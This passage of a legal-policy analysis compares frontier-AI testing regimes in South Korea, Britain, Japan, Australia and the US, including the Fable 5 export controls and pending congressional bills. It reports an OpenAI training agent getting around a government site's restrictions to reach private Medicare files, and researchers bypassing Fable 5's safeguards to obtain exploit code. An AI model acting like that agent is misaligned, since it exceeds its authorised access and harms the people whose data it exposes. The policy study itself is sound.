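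BSA asked the ministry to postpone the notice until an expert group, which the ministry set up in March 2026, had finished reviewing the Act. BSA expected the group to consider whether the compute threshold was still appropriate. Members of the National Assembly want changes too. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) counted nine amendment bills between 22 June and 3 August. One would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety.

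South Korea's penalties are small. According to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, the ministry first orders a company to correct a breach and fines it only if it ignores the order. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300), roughly a fiftieth of California's maximum for one violation. The newspaper also reported a grace period of at least a year in which the government would not investigate or sanction companies. ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선* (2026) adds that officials can still act in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations. The duties apply during the grace period, but a developer that ignores them risks little until at least January 2027.

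### Britain's tests by agreement

Britain's AI Security Institute has considerable experience testing frontier models, but no law requires developers to let it test theirs. The government set it up as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statutory powers. The government said at its founding that it was not a regulator.

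The Institute examines whether models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical and biological weapons, whether models might evade human control, and how well their safeguards work. In 2024, it and the American body that later became CAISI jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the Institute said it had tested more than 30 models and found a way past the safeguards of every system it examined. But the time its experts needed to get past the protections against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. A developer's own report might not include this comparison, because the models may come from different companies.

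The Institute depends on developers for access to their models. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading companies had yet to let it test models before release, although they had agreed at a summit the previous November that governments should have a role in such testing. Cooperation later improved, but a developer can still refuse, delay or limit access without breaking the law. The Institute also cannot stop a release because of what it finds.

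Because the arrangement is informal, the Institute can change its tests without waiting for new regulations, and companies may share more with researchers who cannot fine them. But it works least well when a developer has something to hide or is in a hurry, which is when an outside test would be most useful.

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans, repeated the aim in weaker terms. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the Institute more independence from government. Ministers later postponed it. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier models.

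A week later, on 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The committee, which consists of members of both Houses, can't make the government introduce a bill. Parliament already has the legal power to require tests through an ordinary Act, which the courts cannot strike down.

### Japan's law without penalties

Japan has a law on AI but relies on cooperation. Its parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the Act took full effect on 1 September that year. The Act mainly promotes AI research and use, and it set up a strategy headquarters led by the prime minister.

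Article 7 requires companies that develop or provide AI to cooperate with measures that the national and local governments take under the Act. Article 16 requires the national government to gather information about AI, analyse cases in which improper use has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. A ministry could use these provisions to ask a developer what safety tests it has run, or to advise it to run more.

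The Act does not penalize a developer that refuses. During the bill's passage, the government indicated that it could publicly name companies responsible for serious cases, which might matter to those that care about their reputation in Japan. Other Japanese laws, including privacy and copyright law, still apply and carry their own sanctions, but they do not require evaluations of dangerous capabilities.

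Japan also has an AI Safety Institute, which the government founded in February 2024. The institute's *National status report of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) lists its work on evaluation methods and guides, international standards and conformity assessment. The guides are voluntary for developers. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reports that Japan has since adopted a code of principles for developers and providers of generative AI. An earlier draft covered intellectual property and transparency, and called for companies to comply or explain why they did not.

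The Japanese government has less power than a reporting duty would give it, because it can ask for test results but can't punish a company for withholding them. It does have an official channel for asking, and the guides could become the basis of a binding standard if parliament later created one.

### The Medicare portal incident and Australia's plan

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that the agent was a prototype still in training. It got around the site's restrictions and entered a section that held private files.

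OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, when it emailed a general inbox that staff checked once a day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told a press conference in November that the direct consequences had been minor but the incident was "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported. The federal police said they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened a criminal investigation.

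On 10 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate for mandatory protections and propose a new regulator. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six duties for frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia:

- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
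- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

The announcement came without draft legislation, so none of this is law yet. The government said it would give further details by the end of 2026 and introduce legislation in 2027. It has not said which companies qualify as frontier developers, what counts as a serious risk, how quickly developers must report an incident or how large the penalties will be.

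### Allowing an evaluation and performing one

The third duty in the Australian plan would require companies to allow outside testing of their models. Information Age reports that the country's AI Safety Institute would do the assessments and that companies could face penalties for refusing. This would give the institute a power that its British counterpart lacks.

But a duty to allow an evaluation does not ensure that one takes place. If the institute had too few staff to test Alder's model, Alder could release it untested without breaking this duty, as long as it had not refused access. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find qualified people to do the work. A duty to perform an evaluation would require Alder to find the staff and carry out the test, even if no official asked for it.

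The second proposed duty may fill part of this gap. A company can hardly identify serious risks without examining its model, so Parliament could make this a general duty to evaluate. It could also word the duty so loosely that a company could comply by describing its procedures. The wording will also determine what "independent evaluation" means. Piper Alderman notes that the government must still balance meaningful scrutiny against companies' concerns about access to their models and commercially sensitive information.

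An evaluation just before release would not have prevented the Medicare incident, since the agent was still in training. The proposed duties on security during development and on reporting incidents address it more directly. A government review of the incident made 18 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. One was to consider compulsory reporting, within fixed deadlines, of cyber incidents involving agents and of models that behave in ways their developers did not intend. The review also suggested making it a criminal offence for a company to develop a harmful model without taking reasonable steps to prevent the harm. This would not require any particular test, but a company that had run no tests would find it harder to show that it had taken reasonable steps.

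The government has not yet decided how regulators may use what companies tell them. In October, a parliamentary committee advised it to expand "limited use" protections, which restrict enforcement against a company based on information it volunteered. These might encourage a company to report a problem within hours instead of months. They could also make it harder to penalise a company whose report showed that it had neglected its tests, unless the regulator could obtain the same evidence independently.

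## Can the US president require testing without a new law?

A US president can probably require developers to hand over the results of safety tests they have already run. No existing statute clearly allows a president to order new tests, or to block a model's US release until it passes one. President Biden used a 1950 law to demand reports. President Trump revoked Biden's order and in June 2026 invited developers to submit their models for voluntary testing. Ten days later, his administration used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market.

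### The reports that President Biden demanded

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required companies developing or planning to develop certain AI models to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, how they protected their model weights and the results of their red-team tests. The requirement initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

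Biden relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act. It lets the president obtain information, require reports, and inspect records and property when necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. The president can also use it to study whether American industry could support the national defence. Wilful refusal to comply is punishable by up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $10,000, or both.

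Section 4.2 was a reporting duty, since a company could comply by handing over the information it already had. The order set no pass mark for tests and did not make a model's release depend on the results. Only its planned second stage, based on federal guidance, came close to requiring tests.

On 11 September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. Each company would have had to tell BIS about any training run above the threshold that was under way or planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, including some about red-team results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The proposal did not require anyone to run a test.

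BIS had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The revocation did not change section 705, so a later president could make the same demand. No court decided whether Biden's use of the Act was lawful.

### Could the Defense Production Act support compulsory tests?

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the Trump administration was considering a review system that would give the government first access to new models. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued that the president had no authority to make such a system compulsory. Dean Ball had advised the Trump White House on AI, and Kevin Frazier directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas. They considered three statutes, whose main powers are as follows.

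| Power | What it lets a president do | Difficulty as a basis for compulsory testing |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Make companies accept and prioritise contracts for national defence | Controlling civilian sales requires a finding that the material is scarce |
| Defense Production Act, Title III | Offer loans, grants and other incentives to increase supply | Compels nothing |
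| Defense Production Act, Title VII | Obtain information and inspect records and property | Does not mention running tests |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | Regulate transactions with a foreign interest during a declared emergency | Does not cover a release to Americans |
| Communications Act of 1934 | Take control of communications facilities in a war or some other emergencies | Concerns networks, not the safety of software |

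Ball and Frazier dismissed IEEPA and the Communications Act because courts would probably reject a reading of either law broad enough to cover a review of American companies' products. They called Title VII of the Defense Production Act, which contains section 705, a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials administer the rest of the Act. They said officials usually understand its information power as a way to find weak points in supply chains. In their view, even making a company disclose a model to the government does not fit neatly into the Act.

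They also wrote that Biden had used the Act to require testing, which overstates what section 4.2 did.

A government lawyer could reply that the Act defines "national defense" to include protecting critical infrastructure. A model that can break into power grids or banks clearly bears on that. Section 705 lets the president inspect property as well as documents, so an official who put test questions to a model could claim to be inspecting it. The section also gives the president discretion over which information is necessary.

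That argument is a reasonable one for letting officials test a finished model, but a much weaker one for making the developer do the testing, because a company can only report, or open to inspection, something that already exists. In Alder's case, the president could very probably obtain the 200 virology questions, the answers and the score of 31%. Officials might also get access to the model to ask harder questions. The wording of section 705 does not cover an order to run an uplift study with novices, and nothing in the section would let the president delay the release until the results came in.

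### How courts treat new uses of old statutes

Two lines of Supreme Court decisions make the broader reading harder to defend. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must show that Congress clearly granted it. The Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), when it refused to let the EPA rely on a seldom-used section of the Clean Air Act to shift electricity generation away from coal.

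A decision from earlier that year, *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA*, is a closer parallel. The federal workplace safety agency had told large employers to make their staff either get vaccinated against Covid-19 or take weekly tests. The Court blocked the rule, which covered about 84 million workers, because Congress had given the agency power over workplace hazards, not over public health in general. A developer could similarly argue that Congress passed the Defense Production Act to secure industrial supplies, not to regulate the safety of software.

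A reporting duty would be easier to defend, since it would affect perhaps a dozen companies and cost them little. A power to stop the release of any frontier model would look much more like a major question.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a forty-year-old rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. They still respect discretion that Congress has expressly given, so a president would have some latitude over which information is "necessary or appropriate". But a judge would decide whether the power to obtain information includes the power to make a company run tests to produce it.

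The government may have more freedom when it acts on foreign affairs. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that IEEPA did not authorise the president to impose tariffs. The justices' disagreement over the major questions doctrine in that case matters for export controls. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, and Justice Kavanaugh argued in dissent that it should not apply to foreign affairs at all.

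A president has a stronger legal position when the government is the customer. Federal agencies can refuse to buy a model that has not passed a particular test, and a developer that wants the contract will run it. But courts may object if a president uses contracts to regulate a company's other business. Biden used his power over procurement to require that contractors' staff be vaccinated, and several federal appeals courts blocked the requirement.

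### The June 2026 order

The Trump administration chose a voluntary system. The president was due to sign the order on 21 May 2026, but he called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review could become licensing. A leaked draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model.

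Trump signed a version with a shorter period on 2 June. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Within the same 60 days, agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model qualified and then give the government access to it.

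That access can last up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The general public may wait longer. The threshold depends on cyber capabilities, not computation, so the order would not cover a model that was excellent at biology but poor at hacking.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This only prevents officials from citing section 3 as the source of such a power. Section 5 preserves agencies' authority under other laws and states that nobody can enforce the order against the government in court.

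Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the framework was still unpublished. Outsiders therefore can't tell which tests the government runs, what score makes a model "covered", or what officials ask of a developer whose model does badly.

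### CAISI's agreements

CAISI had been testing models by agreement long before the order. It signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. It became CAISI in June 2025. The government has since renamed it again to replace "AI" with "super intelligence", and by October 2026 ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* was using the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

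The agreements don't give CAISI any power to demand a model or delay its release. Ball and Frazier thought CAISI could do useful work without that power. They proposed that developers give it two or three weeks with a new model, so that officials could warn hospitals, election offices and others about new hacking risks. They argued that companies would cooperate because none would want to be blamed for a wave of cyberattacks after skipping a federal test.

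Ball and Frazier wanted CAISI to use objective evaluations that it disclosed publicly. The June order put the NSA in charge of deciding which models to cover and classified the benchmarks. Secrecy has a benefit, since a published test can show attackers what to look for and lets developers train their models to pass it. But secrecy also stops other researchers from checking whether the test is any good.

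Frazier and Rozenshtein questioned whether CAISI had the capacity to review every model in a 90-day queue, noting that developers had released six models in a recent three-month period.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations for cyber defence.

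Amazon researchers then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers' prompts made the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power.

The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor. In its own tests, several less capable models could also identify them, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but the government published no evidence of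 its own with the order.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* relays a Bloomberg report on the letter.

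Commerce calls this an "is informed" letter because it informs one company that it needs a licence. The department can send one without first making a public rule. It had mostly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

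- section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security
- section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which allows Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

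The rule concerned foreigners, but Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone worldwide, including Americans.

On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind his decision. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they also asked whether other public models had the same capability and what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted.

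On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners and to its own foreign staff. He wrote that the company had put appropriate safeguards in place and had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. It also says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That summary includes no scores, methods or number of attempts, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough CAISI's test was. If CAISI did think so highly of the old safeguards, it is hard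 to see why the government had to act so suddenly.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter as saying that a licence was "no longer required" for either model. Anthropic restored access the next day. It also promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to let officials test those models' safeguards before release.

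### Is access to a model an "export"?

Export law can clearly cover cases where a foreigner obtains a copy of a model's weights. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Rozenshtein points out that this could justify controls on some of Anthropic's foreign employees. The rule does not cover ordinary users, because the weights never leave Anthropic's servers.

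To treat answering a user's question over the internet as an export, Commerce has to say that the company has "released" the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that potential access to technology is not a release if it doesn't reveal the technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS also told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if they did not receive the underlying technology or code. Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

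Under *Loper Bright*, judges give more weight to an agency's view if it has held that view consistently, and Commerce had consistently held the opposite view. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

Commerce has two replies. The first is that a foreign company could send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access transfers some of the technology. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But under export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's machine-readable code is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can reverse-engineer the source code from it. It is therefore difficult to explain why a similar risk should make a chatbot's answers a deemed export.

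Commerce could also reply that some answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein suggests that this could cover instructions for a cyberattack. This is probably Commerce's best argument, but it would justify controlling only those answers, while the June letter was about the models as a whole.

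The provisions Lutnick cited create further problems. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence services in listed countries, but his letter also covered people with no link to them, such as a Canadian accountant. Section 4817 expressly allows Commerce to impose an interim control by informing a person that a licence is required, but it applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with a chance for public comment. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the restriction had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. He was describing the usual practice for "is informed" letters, so his testimony doesn't settle whether Commerce could skip the steps in section 4817.

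### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. It asked the court to cancel the directive, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute.

Legion would have faced a procedural obstacle because the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies, on which the Supreme Court based *Loper Bright*. Courts can still hear claims that an official acted wholly outside the statute or violated the Constitution, but the first kind is difficult to win.

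Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. The court never ruled on whether access is an export, so Commerce can make the same claim again and another company can challenge it. Whether such an order is also a prior restraint on speech is a separate constitutional question.

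### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of commitments on internal controls and audits. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) describes the commitments as voluntary, but notes that such promises can shape what courts and regulators later consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

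Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December, each company is due to have its own safety-monitoring team and an outside auditor, and to announce how it will check whether its models access computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and a committee of each company's board should have met to review compliance by then.

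These commitments resemble the audit in Illinois, but without a statute or penalties. They could gain some legal force indirectly, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A signatory that advertised its compliance while ignoring the Accord would risk such action. Enforcement would punish the false claim, much as a self-set duty does, but would not prescribe a test.

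The president's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). In October it nevertheless told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, Stan, 2026).

### Has voluntary testing become licensing?

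The Center for American Progress, a think tank that often opposes Trump, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the framework is voluntary in name only. It cites the release of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI announced on 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic. At the government's request, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the model broadly.

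Officials have also described export controls as a way to get companies to cooperate. When a member of Congress asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, he replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the path in the June order. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and vice-chair of the task force, has said the government can use export controls against companies that don't cooperate, according to Infobae's *El Pentágono dará a conocer qué leyes rigen a los laboratorios* (2026).

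The think tank calls the directive a stark contradiction of the June order. That is fair as a political claim, but the order's text does not support it as a legal one. Commerce acted under export law, which section 5 did not change. No rule requires a developer to apply for permission, and releasing a model without telling the government would not break the June order.

The timing also weakens the argument a little. The restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 both came before officials had finished the framework, so they show how the administration behaved without one. OpenAI called its limited release a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. Since August, the framework may have made the process more orderly or more coercive, but outsiders can't tell which because it is secret.

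The administration has something closer to voluntary testing backed by a threat. The threat resembles the EPA's leverage over new chemicals, but a statute gives the EPA that power and sets a timetable. Developers do not know in advance what would trigger a letter from Commerce, and they have no published standard to meet to get it lifted.

This leaves room for favouritism, a particular concern in Anthropic's case. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk during a dispute over military uses of its models, and in August a federal judge called measures against it "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That ruling did not concern the export controls, which Kessler said rested on the government's own assessment of the risk.

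The threat is also limited because export law applies only when there is a foreign recipient. A developer that could verify its users and staff as American might therefore keep a model running in the United States, but few companies could do this quickly, and most would lose much of their market. A company that wanted to challenge Commerce's authority would probably have to go to court while its model stayed offline. Anthropic negotiated instead and had both models back online within three weeks.

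## Could Congress require evaluations, and what do the current bills propose?

Congress could pass a statute requiring developers to evaluate frontier models, which would give officials the clear power that existing laws do not. Two of the bills before Congress would make a model's release depend on government testing or review, and another would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside assessors. As of early December 2026, none of these bills had become law.

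### Why the commerce power is enough

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states and with foreign countries. Selling access to a model nationwide is interstate commerce, and Congress can regulate how companies make a product as well as how they sell it. In *United States v. Darby* (1941), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on shipping goods between states if the workers who made them earned less than the minimum wage. The federal drug and chemicals laws rest on the same power.

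Models that a company uses only in-house are a slightly harder case, but Congress can also regulate local activity that substantially affects the national market. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court applied this principle to patients who used home-grown cannabis and never sold any. A model that helps write a company's next commercial product has a much closer link to commerce.

Congress's commerce power has limits. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Court struck down a ban on guns near schools, partly because the statute did not require a connection with commerce in each case. Drafters now routinely write that connection into bills, and the main AI bills include it. In 2012, five justices concluded that the commerce power did not let Congress make people buy health insurance, because Congress can use it to regulate only what people are already doing. That limit would not help a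 company that is already training and selling models.

### What a statute has to settle

Congress can leave details to an agency, but not the basic policy. Under the nondelegation doctrine, a statute must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for lacking one in only two cases, both in 1935. In 2001 it let the EPA set air quality limits at whatever level was "requisite to protect the public health". In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a scheme that lets the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set the charges that pay for subsidised phone and internet services. Three justices dissented, so a careful drafter would still make the main choices in the statute.

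Those choices include which developers the law covers and which risks they must test for. Congress doesn't need to write the tests itself and could tell an agency to choose ones that measure whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, much as it lets the EPA name the protocols for testing a chemical. A law that told an agency to require "appropriate tests", without naming a danger or a purpose, would be easier to challenge.

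Giving the decision to a private evaluator carries a separate legal risk. In 1936 the Court struck down a law that let large coal producers help to fix wages and hours for their competitors. In the 2025 case, the Court allowed a private company to calculate figures for the FCC because the FCC made the decision. A law that has an AI evaluator advise an official should therefore survive a similar challenge. It would be more vulnerable if the evaluator's verdict alone could keep a model off the market.

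A statute should also state how a developer can challenge an agency's decision in court. By default, a company can ask a court to set aside a final agency decision that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers. Congress can change which court reviews the decision, when it does so and what standard it applies. Congress can also decide whether a model stays available during the case, which may matter more to a developer than who wins.

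### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025, would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme. The Act would cover any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, so a nondelegation challenge would have little basis.

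A developer would have to take part in the programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Releasing a system without doing so would be illegal and carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

The bill makes taking part in testing a condition of release, but it sets no pass mark and gives the Energy Secretary no express power to block a model because of its results. The department's testers would have to be as skilled as sophisticated attackers, so they would probably get past the refusals that spoiled Alder's virology test. If they found that the model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, Alder would receive a formal report and could still release the model.

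The sponsors mainly want evidence for a later law. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill doesn't limit how long a test can take. A developer that had handed over everything could argue that it was already taking part in the programme and was free to release its model. The department could reply that taking part means waiting for the result, and an understaffed programme could then delay a model's release indefinitely. The ban on release also has no starting date of its own. If the department missed its 90-day deadline, developers would have no programme to join, and a court would have to decide whether they could release anything.

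### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the most detailed of the bills. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees the same day. The bill grew out of Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that CAISI would have licensed the outside assessors under that draft. The July bill gives this job to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department.

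The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the ones below it.

- Any company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and pay for a yearly outside audit of whether they did. A company is large if it has had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years.
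- Very large developers must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether their precautions are adequate. They are companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period.

The spending test would cover some well-funded start-ups that the state laws miss. A start-up that spent enough would count as a large developer once its revenue over three years passed $50 million.

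The first two tiers impose reporting duties and duties that developers set for themselves. The third comes closer to a mandated evaluation standard, because the law would specify who must do the assessment and what it must establish. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, emphasises this difference between checking whether a developer follows its framework and checking whether the framework is good enough. Alder's revenue would fall well short of the top tier, so its auditor would check whether it had run the virology test it promised, but no licensed assessor would ask whether that was the right test.

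For very large developers, precautions would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Organisations applying for a licence to assess models would write the tests, not Congress or the Commerce Department. Each applicant would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the under secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate. Two licensed assessors could therefore test similar models in different ways.

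An assessor must report at least every six months and can recommend changes. The developer then has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about them. The bill does not expressly require the developer to make the changes, though the Commerce Department could make rules on when developers must correct problems.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, safety frameworks must meet minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department. Section 3 of the bill directs the department to write those requirements, but section 4, which contains the developers' duty and the penalty of up to $1 million a day, never mentions them. A court would probably read the two sections together, since the requirements would otherwise have no purpose, but a company facing a large fine would still argue that section 4 doesn't oblige it to meet them.

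Missed deadlines would not stop developers from releasing models. Large developers would need a framework a year after the bill became law, even if the department had not yet written its minimum requirements. The licensed assessments would start a year after the department first licensed an organisation with room for a client, and would never start if it licensed none. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the under secretary's many jobs under the bill, including making the rules, granting the licences and reviewing incident reports. The bill itself raises money for the office only through a fee to cover the cost of registering developers.

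### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Developers would not need permission in advance, so this power is not a release condition.

The Secretary would first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary would then have 30 days to decide, and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding based on current facts. If the Secretary had not decided the developer's case before the provisional order lapsed, no final order could follow. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

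Courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. A developer would then have to sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could set the order aside if it was arbitrary or unlawful. A model could therefore be offline for more than twice as long as Fable 5 was in June before its developer could challenge the evidence in court.

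The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. But this rule might not have prevented the letter that took Fable 5 offline, because the Commerce Department gave other grounds for it. In a similar case, the department could say its concern was serious but fell short of an imminent catastrophe.

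A court could also stop a release by making a developer follow its own framework. The attorney general, or a state attorney general who had opted in to receive reports, could ask a judge for such an order. If the framework promised to hold back models that scored above 50%, the judge could enforce that promise before the release instead of only fining the company afterwards.

### The American AI Security Act

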